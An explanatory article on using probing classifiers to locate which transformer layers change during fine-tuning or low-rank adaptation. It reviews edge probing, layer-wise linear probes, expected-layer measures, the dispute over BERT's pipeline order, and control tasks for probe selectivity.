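# Probing classifiers for locating what changes in transformer layers during adaptation

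## Layers, adaptation and what a probe is asked to show

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of a text, such as the part of speech of a word, from the internal vectors of a larger neural network. The larger network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. If the predictions are good, the vectors contain some information about the property. Researchers also use probes to compare two versions of one network. They take a transformer (the kind of network behind nearly all current language models), train it further for some task, run probes on every layer before and after, and treat the differences in accuracy as evidence of what the further training changed and in which layers. This takes little compute and the results are easy to plot, but it is harder to determine what they show about the network.

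### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a transformer processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. BERT, the Google model used in most of the early before-and-after studies, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Its smaller version represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers and passes these vectors through 12 layers (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). The layers share one design, but each has its own weights. Within a layer, an attention step mixes some of the content of the other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately.

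A hidden state is the vector a layer outputs for one token. BERT-base has 12 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 120 hidden states, not counting the vectors that enter layer 1, which are called layer 0 by convention. Each hidden state depends on the weights of its own layer and all earlier layers, so changing the weights of layer 3 can alter the hidden states at layer 3 and every layer above it.

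In BERT, each token can attend to tokens on both sides. BERT also puts a special classification token at the start of every input, and that token's top-layer hidden state serves as a summary of the sentence. In the GPT models and most chat models since, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens to its left, so only the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole prompt.

### Pretraining and adaptation

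Pretraining is the long first stage of training, and it needs no human labels. Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, hiding 15% of the tokens and training the model to predict them. They also trained it to judge whether one passage had followed another in the original text. GPT-style models learn to predict the next token. Pretraining produces the base model. Adaptation is any further training for a particular task or behaviour, and it produces the adapted model.

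The oldest way to adapt these models is full fine-tuning. For a classification task, Devlin and colleagues added one new layer on top of BERT, with 768 weights for each possible label, then trained the new weights and all 110 million of BERT's own weights together on labelled examples. Because this procedure can change any weight in the network, it is interesting to ask where the changes happened.

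A full copy of the weights for every task becomes very expensive at the size of GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation as a cheaper route. They freeze each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and learn only a correction to it, the product of a tall thin matrix $B$ ($d \times r$) and a short wide one $A$ ($r \times k$), with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For an input $x$ the output becomes

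$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

For a 768 by 768 matrix and $r = 4$, the correction has 6,144 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. $B$ starts at zero, so at the first step the adapted model computes exactly what the base model does. After training, an engineer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and discard the two small matrices, so the adapted model takes no more computation to run than the base model, as *BaLoRA* (2026) notes in its summary of LoRA. The merged network has the same layers and vector widths as the base model, so a probe can take its input from the same place in both.

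Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant, typically through example conversations, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Researchers have also applied probes to this kind of adaptation. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses linear probes at every layer to separate preferred answers from rejected ones, and *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base and post-trained models from six families. The starting point of such a comparison is partly a matter of convention, because it depends on which training stages the study counts as adaptation. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) notes that the released base model of OLMo 3, an open model family, has already gone through a mid-training stage and a stage for long texts, both after the first stage of pretraining.

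### The probe in symbols

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, supplies a compact notation. Let $f$ be the model under study, which maps an input $x$ to an output, and let $f_l(x)$ be what it computes at layer $l$. Let $z$ be the property of interest. The probe is a second, separate function

$$g_l : f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z},$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the predicted value of $z$. In Belinkov's example, $f$ classifies the sentiment of a text, and $g$ predicts parts of speech from the hidden states that $f$ produces along the way.

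To build a probe, a researcher collects texts with known values of $z$, runs them through $f$, and stores the hidden states from layer $l$. The researcher then trains $g_l$ on some of the pairs $(f_l(x), z)$ and tests it on the rest. The weights of $f$ stay frozen throughout, so training the probe does not change the model. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without altering what they measure.

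Their linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$. For each label, it adds a bias to a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state $h$, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. With 768 inputs and 17 part-of-speech tags, the probe has 13,073 trainable parameters. Training it is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. Other researchers use small neural networks with one or two hidden layers, which can also detect properties that a linear probe can't separate. A property is decodable at a layer if a stated kind of probe can predict it from the hidden states there, so decodability is always relative to the kind of probe.

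On $N$ test examples, the accuracy at layer $l$ is the share that the probe gets right:

$$a_l(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[g_l(f_l(x_i)) = z_i\right].$$

Plotted against $l$, these accuracies form the model's layer profile. The before-and-after method rests on the difference between two such profiles,

$$\Delta_l = a_l(f_{\text{adapted}}) - a_l(f_{\text{base}}),$$

usually with a fresh probe for each model and each layer. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, report this quantity for BERT and two of its relatives, averaged over the lower and the upper half of the network. Their study took 390 probes on 12 models.

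### An invented example

Suppose someone fine-tunes a 12-layer model to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and probes it before and after fine-tuning for whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The numbers below are made up.

| Layer | Base model | Adapted model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 8 | 84% | 84% | 0 |
| 9 | 83% | 84% | +1 |
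| 10 | 81% | 84% | +3 |
| 11 | 78% | 84% | +6 |
| 12 | 76% | 80% | +4 |

The two profiles coincide up to layer 8 and then separate, differing by six points at layer 11. The usual conclusion is that fine-tuning added information about grammatical number near the top of the network and did not change the lower layers.

Alain and Bengio point out that a network cannot create information about its input, so "added" is a little too strong. Each layer computes its hidden states from those of the layer below. By the data processing inequality, the complete set of hidden states at layer 11 therefore holds at most as much information about $z$ as the complete set at layer 10, and neither holds more than the text itself. A single token's hidden state can gain information, because attention brings it in from other tokens. Later layers can also make information easier for a simple classifier to extract.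 Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a dump of raw file data. The raw data holds more information, but only the photograph helps a person who has to run from the lion.

The table also suggests that fine-tuning stopped the upper layers from making number harder to read, which is a simpler explanation than addition. In the base model, accuracy peaks at layer 8 and then falls, while in the adapted model it stays at 84% through layer 11. A plot of $\Delta_l$ alone would not distinguish the two explanations. A peak before the final layer is common. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) finds that intermediate layers beat the final one in all the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models it considers, with the best results around 70% of the way up in Qwen3 and about halfway up in the other two families.

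Even in the weaker wording, the step from "six points at layer 11" to "this is what fine-tuning did" needs four premises.

1. The accuracy reflects the hidden states and not the probe's own learning. A probe has thousands of weights and a labelled training set, so it can learn a good deal by itself. Alain and Bengio put probes on an image network that had received no training at all, and the random features of its layers still cut the error in recognising handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. Taking the difference between two models removes whatever the probe would have learned equally well from both, but nothing guarantees that the two amounts are equal. One check is selectivity, which subtracts the probe's accuracy on random labels.

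2. The difference exceeds the noise. With 1,000 test sentences, a gap between 78% and 84% has a standard error of about 1.7 points if the two scores are independent, and six points is comfortably outside it. With 100 sentences the standard error is about 5.5 points and the result could easily be luck, the more so if someone picked out layer 11 because its gap was the largest of twelve. Training adds variation of its own. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, train each of their probes five times from different starting weights and report the spread. They left the large version of BERT out of their study because its results varied so much from one fine-tuning run to the next.

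3. The probe took its input from the right token. A sentence has one hidden state per token at every layer, and the researcher must choose one of them or average them all. The choice can favour one of the two models. Devlin and colleagues warn that the top-layer vector of BERT's classification token is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until fine-tuning makes it one, so a gain at that token may reflect a change in where the model gathers information that was present elsewhere all along.

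4. The model uses what the probe finds. Belinkov regards the gap between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the whole approach: the two go through separate training, and nothing in the probe's score depends on what the model outputs. It is easy to slide past this. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear classifier that predicts whether statements are true with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and concludes that the model is determining their truth in its early to middle layers. The accuracy supports the claim that truth is decodable there. Whether anything later in the network depends on it is a further question, which is presumably why *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* records the model's own answer next to the probe's.

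If the first three premises hold and the last one fails, we can still conclude that grammatical number became more decodable at layer 11 after fine-tuning, though this is a smaller finding than the usual conclusion. Mosbach and colleagues argue for similar caution, since the changes in probe accuracy in their experiments had possible explanations other than gained or lost linguistic knowledge.

### Where the method came from

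Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 papers on static word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers to predict part of speech, case, gender and tense in up to seven languages, and compared the results with a floor (always guessing the most common class) and an approximate ceiling (guessing each word's most common class). Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, predicted facts about countries and cities, and did well even on telephone calling codes, apparently because the codes follow geography. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested sentence vectors for length, word content and word order, on the premise that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from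 a vector, the vector does not usefully encode it. Their classifier identified which of two words came first 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing, even from a plain average of word vectors, which ignores order. They suspected that some words simply tend to precede others in English. The same year, Alain and Bengio put probes on successive layers of image networks. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, compared layers in translation systems and found that the first layer of a two-layer encoder predicted parts of speech better than the second, although the second layer improved the translations. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, applied ten probing tasks to three sentence encoders, each trained in eight ways, and so compared the same architecture under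 different training a year before Tenney and colleagues and Liu and colleagues probed the layers of pretrained models such as BERT.

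## How Tenney et al. and Liu et al. probed each layer

Researchers who probe transformers layer by layer usually build on two 2019 papers: *What do you learn from context?*, by Tenney, Xia and colleagues, and *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, by Liu, Gardner and colleagues. Both groups probed pretrained encoders (networks that turn tokens into vectors) with frozen weights. Neither group measured a model before and after fine-tuning, so their papers provide probing methods and describe the base model, but anything they say about fine-tuning is inference. Tenney and colleagues noted that fine-tuning might make more information accessible and left the question to future work. Merchant and colleagues later studied it with the same probes.

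Bibliographies date the Tenney paper to either 2018 or 2019. The group submitted it in 2018 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that sent out its decisions around Christmas and met in May 2019, according to the blog post *ICLR 2019* (2019). An earlier version of the abstract covers three encoders and ranks ELMo first. ELMo is a language model built from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes words one at a time. The revised paper adds BERT, which Google released after the submission.

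The revision also let the probe use all of GPT's layers, whereas the original had used only the top layer and the word vectors. GPT's average F1 (a score out of 100 that balances missed labels against false ones) is 83.2 with the narrower input and 84.4 with all layers, the same as ELMo's. ELMo's lead had therefore depended on which GPT layers the probe could use.

### One sentence through an edge probe

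An edge probe predicts a label for one span of words, or for a pair of spans, from the hidden states of the tokens in those spans. It is called an edge probe because a labelled relation between two spans can be represented as an edge in a graph. For example, semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom. Given the spans "eat" and "strawberry ice cream" from the sentence "I eat strawberry ice cream", the probe should predict that the second span is the thing eaten.

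The frozen encoder processes the whole sentence and outputs a vector $e_i$ for each token. The probe first projects each vector in a span down to 256 numbers, with separate weights for the two spans ($k = 1, 2$), because it may need different information from a verb than from its object:

$$e_i^{(k)} = A^{(k)}e_i + b^{(k)}.$$

It then pools each span into one vector. A learned scoring vector $w^{(k)}$ gives every token in the span a score, softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the span's vector is the weighted sum:

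$$r^{(k)} = \sum_{i \in s_k} a_i^{(k)} e_i^{(k)}, \qquad a_i^{(k)} = \mathrm{softmax}_{i \in s_k}\left(w^{(k)} \cdot e_i^{(k)}\right).$$

"Eat" is a single token, so its weight is 1. The tokens of "strawberry ice cream" might get weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The probe joins the two pooled vectors into one vector of 512 numbers and passes it through a small two-layer network. A sigmoid then gives each of the 66 role labels a probability. Sigmoids allow several labels to be true at once, which some of the tasks need, whereas softmax would make the probabilities sum to 1.

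The probe receives only the vectors for "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", so the word "I" can affect its answer only through what the encoder has already mixed into those vectors. This design ensures that if the probe correctly predicts how two spans relate, the information came from the encoder or from the words in the spans themselves.

Tenney et al. wanted to limit what the probe could learn by itself. For BERT-base, though, the two projections alone have 393,728 trainable parameters, about thirty times as many as the linear part-of-speech probe described earlier. Control tasks, introduced later, test how much a probe of that size learns by itself.

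The group converted eight standard tasks to this format. The first six examples below come from the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand".

| Task | Span or spans | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | brand | noun |
| Constituents | is a global brand | verb phrase |
| Dependencies | thing; is | subject of the verb |
| Named entities | Disney | organisation |
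| Semantic roles | is; The important thing about Disney | argument 1 |
| Coreference | Disney; it | same entity |
| Semantic proto-roles | endorsed; It (in "It endorsed the White House strategy") | aware, existed afterwards and others |
| Relation classification | burst; pressure (in a sentence about a burst pipe) | cause and effect |

The probe always receives the correct spans and only has to label them. This is easier than the full task, in which a system must also find the spans, so the scores are not comparable with those of a complete parser.

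### What the baselines isolate

A high score on part of speech means little by itself, since a word like "brand" is a noun in almost any sentence. Tenney and colleagues therefore ran the same kind of probe on three weaker sources of vectors for comparison.

The lexical baseline uses layer 0, where each vector depends on the word or word fragment but not on its neighbours. The performance gap between this baseline and the full encoder measures how much context contributes.

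Randomised ELMo keeps the trained word layer and replaces every weight above it with random orthonormal matrices. It still combines each word with its context, and it clearly beat the lexical baseline. The learned weights accounted for a little over 70% of ELMo's total improvement over that baseline, and the architecture accounted for the rest.

The narrow-window baseline adds a convolution to the word vectors, which gives the probe each word and one or two neighbours on either side. Whatever ELMo adds beyond this must come from more distant words. One neighbour on each side closes 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo, and two close 79%. On constituents, the wider window matches ELMo. ELMo's advantage appears at long range, where its dependency score is only 7 points lower for words eight tokens apart than for adjacent words, while the window baselines' scores drop quickly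 with distance.

"Random encoder" can mean quite different things. Liu and colleagues also probed an untrained ELMo, and the average score fell from 52.14 at layer 0 to 39.26 at layer 1. Their word layer was untrained too, and they put a linear probe on one layer at a time. Tenney and colleagues kept the trained word layer and let a larger probe combine it with the layers above. Researchers who subtract a random baseline should specify which kind they used, because the fully untrained one would make pretraining look far more impressive.

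The table gives F1 scores from Tenney and colleagues for the two strongest encoder families they tested.

| Task | ELMo, word layer | ELMo, full | BERT-large, word layer | BERT-large, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Named entities | 92.0 | 95.6 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
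| Semantic roles | 74.1 | 90.1 | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference (OntoNotes) | 75.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Proto-roles (first dataset) | 80.1 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Relation classification | 55.7 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 82.4 |

Context helps most on tasks about sentence structure and least on proto-roles, and Tenney et al. concluded that these encoders capture syntax better than meaning. The same pattern holds within semantic role labeling, where ELMo's context adds 19.0 points on core roles, which follow syntax closely, and 8.8 on roles such as purpose or cause. The lexical baseline, which uses only ELMo's word layer, does about equally well on both. Context also adds 22 points on relation classification, a task meant to require semantic reasoning, but many of the answers follow from a single word elsewhere in the sentence, such as "caused". When Tenney et al. gave the lexical baseline an unordered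 list of the sentence's words, it recovered more than 70% of that gain.

Raw differences in score are hard to compare across tasks. ELMo's 6.3-point gain on part of speech removes 66% of the remaining errors, even though it is smaller than the 15.4-point gain on constituents. Ranking properties by how many points they gained during fine-tuning can mislead for the same reason.

BERT-large's largest well-measured gain over ELMo is 7.4 points on OntoNotes coreference, which cuts ELMo's errors by more than 40%. It gained 7.8 points on a small set of deliberately ambiguous pronouns, but the 95% interval there is about six points either way, and individual runs scored from the mid-50s to the high 60s.

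For layer-wise work, the most important result is that the average score rose by 1 to 3 points when the probe learned a weighted mix of all layers instead of taking the top layer joined to the word vectors. With the top layer, BERT-large scores 84.2, slightly below BERT-base at 84.8. With the mix, it scores 87.3, against 86.3 for BERT-base. Tenney and colleagues took this to mean that the most relevant information is in the intermediate layers.

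### A linear probe on every layer

Liu and colleagues probed each layer separately. They used 17 tasks to test six encoders: three versions of ELMo (one of them a transformer), OpenAI's first GPT, and both sizes of BERT. Some tasks label single words, for example with a part of speech or the type of phrase two or three levels above the word in the parse tree. Others mark the boundaries of names and phrases, or flag grammatical errors. The rest concern pairs of words. For a pair, the probe receives both vectors and their element-by-element product, $[w_1, w_2, w_1 \odot w_2]$, because a linear probe cannot multiply its inputs. To test whether the probe could tell if two words were related, they added one false example for each true one, so guessing scores 50%.

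With linear probes, BERT-large averaged 85.07 and GloVe, a set of static word vectors, averaged 59.94. Both averages cover ten of the scores. BERT-large's average uses the best layer for each score, so no single layer reaches 85.07. Specialised systems without pretraining averaged 83.44. The linear probes on the frozen BERT-large network beat these systems overall but scored well below them on named entities (84.44 against 91.38).

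A selection of BERT-large's 24 layers illustrates the profiles. Supertags are detailed labels for a word's syntactic role, and the great-grandparent task is to predict the phrase type three levels above a word in the parse tree.

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 89.84 | 96.14 | 96.48 | 96.67 | 96.10 | 92.60 | 13 and 14 |
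| Supertags | 71.06 | 90.91 | 92.82 | 94.28 | 93.06 | 87.65 | 16 |
| Great-grandparent | 46.17 | 60.80 | 64.51 | 67.90 | 64.86 | 57.95 | 16 |
| Named entities | 53.95 | 74.30 | 83.00 | 84.34 | 84.25 | 74.83 | 17 |
| Grammatical errors | 13.44 | 31.44 | 37.27 | 45.37 | 46.07 | 41.29 | 19 |
| Coreference (pairs) | 73.75 | 74.02 | 75.13 | 75.15 | 80.94 | 79.35 | 21 |

No single layer is best for every task, but the best layers are near the middle or somewhat above it, and the top layer is never the best. Liu and colleagues call a layer transferable if it works well for many different tasks. The most transferable layers are the middle ones in transformers and the first one in the LSTM versions of ELMo.

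Some of these peaks are more informative than others. Part-of-speech accuracy stays within 0.7 points from layer 6 to layer 20, so its peak at layer 13 does little to show where that information is located. The coreference score rises sharply, from 75.93 at layer 17 to 80.47 at layer 19, but it shows no such rise in BERT-base, where it gains only about two points between layer 0 and the best layer.

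Liu and colleagues suspected that upper layers do worse on the probing tasks because they specialise in the pretraining task and become less useful for other tasks. They checked this on the ELMo family by training a fresh word predictor on each layer. In the LSTM versions, higher layers were consistently better at predicting words and worse at the probing tasks. In the transformer version, the top layer predicted words best, but the layers below it followed no steady trend. The explanation therefore fits LSTMs better than transformers.

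### What Liu et al. inferred about fine-tuning

When a linear probe fails, either the vector lacks the information or the probe is too simple to extract it. Liu and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by using stronger probes, again on the original ELMo rather than a transformer. On great-grandparent labels, the linear probe scored 67.50, a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a small network with one hidden layer) 78.80, and an LSTM followed by a linear layer 84.96. The last two have nearly the same number of parameters, but the LSTM can also combine the vectors of different words. On grammatical errors, the MLP and the LSTM scored almost the same, at 47.45 and 48.90, against 29.37 for the linear probe, so that task needed little beyond the extra capacity.

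From the great-grandparent result, Liu et al. concluded that pretrained encoders don't capture some specific kinds of syntactic information, and that a task which depends on such information needs context-mixing trained for that task. This can be done by fine-tuning the encoder or by training a new network on top of frozen features. The second conclusion is reasonable, but the first is weaker, because an LSTM probe also uses the vectors of other words. The missing information may have been in ELMo's output, at tokens the other probes never received. The information behind the MLP's 11-point gain was certainly in the word's own vector, in a form that a linear probe could not use.

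Liu and colleagues also inferred which layers should change most during fine-tuning. Because the upper LSTM layers are more specific to word prediction, they "likely have to be fine-tuned a bit more" to suit a new task, while the lowest layer may not benefit from fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues offered this as support for gradual unfreezing, which starts by updating the top layer and unfreezes the lower ones step by step. Their guess is sensible, but they didn't measure any change in the layers, and they didn't find the same trend in word-prediction specificity in transformers. The paper therefore isn't evidence that fine-tuning BERT mostly alters its upper layers.

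Liu et al. also trained twelve copies of ELMo from scratch on the same small corpus, each on a different task, and probed them all. Language modelling gave the best average score, but training on a closely related task usually gave better results on an individual probing task. A language model trained on far more text beat all twelve on average. At the first layer, it scored 79.05, compared with about 66.5 for the best of the small models. The experiment shows that the training task affects what a probe can decode, but it compares separate networks rather than following one through adaptation.

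### Assigning a property to a layer

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, kept the edge probes but applied them to BERT alone, and defined two measures of where a property is located. They thought the simplest method, naming the layer where a probe scores highest, was too crude, since information about a span may be spread over several layers and the encoder may discard some of it higher up. They froze the weights because fine-tuning would let the encoder rearrange its representations to suit the probing task, which is the kind of rearrangement a before-and-after study is designed to detect.

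Their first measure comes from the layer mixing already described. For each task, the probe receives a blend of all layers from 0 to $L$,

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)},$$

where the weights $s_\ell$ are positive and sum to 1, and $\gamma$ sets the overall scale. Training adjusts the weights together with the rest of the probe. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

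$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell.$$

Cumulative scoring, the other measure, uses a series of probes. The first has access only to layer 0, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full model. Each added layer brings a gain in F1,

$$\Delta_\ell = \mathrm{Score}(P_\ell) - \mathrm{Score}(P_{\ell-1}),$$

and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

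$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}.$$

Here $\Delta_\ell$ compares two probes on one model, whereas the earlier $\Delta_l$ compared two models at one layer. The sum starts at layer 1, so it excludes examples that a probe already classifies correctly from the word vectors, as well as examples that no probe classifies correctly at any layer.

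Here are both measures for two tasks on an invented model with three layers.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, mixing weight | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | centre of gravity 2.40 |
| Task A, cumulative F1 | 60 | 80 | 84 | 85 | expected layer 1.24 |
| Task B, mixing weight | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | centre of gravity 1.70 |
| Task B, cumulative F1 | 60 | 64 | 74 | 80 | expected layer 2.10 |

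For task A, the centre of gravity is $0(0.05) + 1(0.10) + 2(0.25) + 3(0.60) = 2.40$. Its gains are 20, 4 and 1, so the expected layer is $(1 \cdot 20 + 2 \cdot 4 + 3 \cdot 1)/25 = 1.24$. Task B has a centre of gravity of 1.70 and gains of 4, 10 and 6, so its expected layer is $(4 + 20 + 18)/20 = 2.10$. Task A is therefore higher in the network than task B by centre of gravity but lower by expected layer.

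Both calculations are correct. Most of task A's examples are easy, and layer 1 is enough to classify them. Once the probe can use every layer, it gives the most weight to layer 3, perhaps because that layer holds the information for both easy and hard examples in one convenient form. BERT-large shows much the same pattern. Tenney, Das and Pavlick found that for many tasks the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, which they attributed to shallow shortcuts, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20.

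The expected layer can also fall below the first layer it averages over, because some gains can be negative. Adding a layer can lower the score when the probe overfits to distracting features, which Tenney et al. saw in the last one or two layers. Suppose the cumulative scores for layers 0 to 3 are 60, 70, 75 and 70. The gains are then 10, 5 and −5, and the expected layer is $(10 + 10 - 15)/10 = 0.5$, which is below layer 1, the first layer in the average.

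The two measures would capture different things in a before-and-after comparison. If fine-tuning made the top layer slightly easier for the probe to use, the centre of gravity could rise by several layers while the cumulative scores barely changed. A shift in either number needs to be read alongside the underlying scores.

### The dispute over the pipeline order

Older language software often worked as a pipeline in which one program tagged parts of speech, another parsed the sentence, and later ones found names, assigned roles and linked pronouns to people. Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported that BERT's layers follow roughly this order, with parts of speech earliest, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order and relative depths were similar in BERT-base and BERT-large. Information for syntactic tasks was concentrated in a few layers, while the weights used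 to combine layers were close to uniform for proto-roles and relation classification.

The order holds on average but not for every sentence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on BERT-base first label "toronto" as a place. Role labelling is supposedly a later stage than entity labelling, but it finishes first here. The conference poster shows the role probe settling on "the thing smoked" by layer 2 or 3, and the entity label changing from place to organisation (the sports team) between layers 3 and 7.

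Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the finding but disputed its interpretation. They suspected that distance mattered as well as the type of task. A name usually spans a few adjacent words, while a pronoun may be far from its antecedent, and BERT may need more layers to connect distant words. They sorted the test examples by context length, the distance between the outermost words involved, and recomputed the expected layer for each range. At every range, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities. But when they compared long dependencies (nine tokens or more) with short names (three to five), the order reversed. By varying the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks.

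This objection applies to only some comparisons between base and adapted models. Probing both models on the same test sentences holds context length fixed, so context length cannot explain a difference between them on one task. It can still distort a claim that fine-tuning affected semantic tasks in higher layers than syntactic ones. Slobodkin and colleagues recommend comparing tasks at matched context lengths. In their data, matching increased the gap in expected layer more than fiftyfold for one pair of tasks and reduced it by 86% for another.

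In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) correlated each published summary statistic with the positions of the eight tasks in the classical pipeline. The correlation was very strong for the expected layer ($r = 0.933$, $p = 0.0005$), but weak for the centre of gravity, where it could easily be chance ($r = 0.319$, $p = 0.44$). The original paper had reported a consistent trend across both.

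They also doubted that the expected layer measures depth, because layer numbers are ordinal. Layer 8 comes after layer 4 but isn't necessarily twice as deep, so they argue that averaging layer numbers is a fallacy. The largest gain falls within the first four layers in every task, and in the first layer in six of the eight. The "late" tasks differ mainly in that their smaller gains are spread more evenly over the rest of the network, which raises the average. On this reading, BERT could carry surface, syntactic and semantic information in parallel across its layers, with semantic information spread more evenly than the other two.

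The complaint about averaging is fair, though the Pearson correlations Niu and colleagues rely on also treat pipeline positions as evenly spaced numbers. Their point about spread seems stronger. If a task improves at layer 1 and small gains continue up to layer 24, its expected layer falls somewhere in the middle, even if nothing in particular happens there.

They found a similar problem with a second well-known result. In 2019, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah had used the ten probing tasks of Conneau and colleagues to conclude that BERT keeps surface information in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The rank correlation between each task's best layer and its supposed level was 0.596 over all ten tasks, but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks. For verb tense, accuracies at layers 6 and 11 differed by 0.3 points.

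Niu and colleagues then built their own probe, GridLoc, which learns separate weights over layers and over token positions for each sentence. They ran it with 20 random seeds. The probe again relied on lower layers for surface tasks, but it still did not separate syntactic from semantic tasks by layer (a rank correlation of 0.134). The layer it relied on most also varied with the sentence and the seed. On a task about swapped words, the standard deviation of that layer's position across sentences was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another.

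Later work has kept the idea of a rough progression but dropped the strict stages. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review that coded 56 probing studies for the layers where syntax is easiest to decode, describes a gradual and overlapping transformation across layers. The layers also differ between models, as *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) reports for close relatives of BERT. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) cites evidence that the move from surface features to abstract ones happens earlier in larger and newer models, such as Llama and OLMo, than in BERT's generation. The depth at which a property is found in BERT is therefore a poor guide to its depth in these newer models.

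## How much of the accuracy comes from the probe itself

A part-of-speech probe can reach 97% accuracy in two ways. The hidden states may already separate nouns from verbs, so that the probe only has to find the boundary. Or the hidden states may do little more than identify each word, and the probe may learn from its labelled examples that "brand" is a noun and "endorsed" is a verb. In that case, the knowledge of grammar is in the probe rather than the network. Adaptation can change how a network represents grammar or how easily a probe recognises words, and either change would affect the probe's accuracy.

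### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to measure how accurate a probe can be through memorising alone. A control task keeps the hidden states and the type of probe but replaces the real labels with random ones. For part of speech, Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English newspaper text labelled with 45 tags.

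1. List every distinct word form in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each form, with common tags coming up more often, as they do in the real data.
3. Give that tag to every occurrence of the form, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a new probe of the same type on these labels, and test it on held-out sentences.

Suppose "run" is randomly assigned the preposition tag, which it keeps in both "a long run" and "they run". The tag has no basis in English, so the network cannot have learned it during pretraining. To predict it correctly, a probe has to identify the word from its vector and memorise its tag. Even a probe that memorised every training word would score a little under 100%, because it could only guess the tags of test words that never occur in the training sentences.

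Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it for several probes on the first of ELMo's two contextual layers.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

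Replacing the linear probe with the large MLP adds 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. The MLP's 97.3% is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since the same probe learns random tags almost as well. The control task only measures what a probe can learn, so this doesn't prove that the MLP solved the real task by memorising. Even the linear probe, which has 46,125 parameters for 1,024 inputs and 45 tags, gets 71.2% of the random tags right.

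Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It did not help the large MLP, whose selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1 at a dropout rate of 0.4. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and lowered real accuracy by only 0.1 points.

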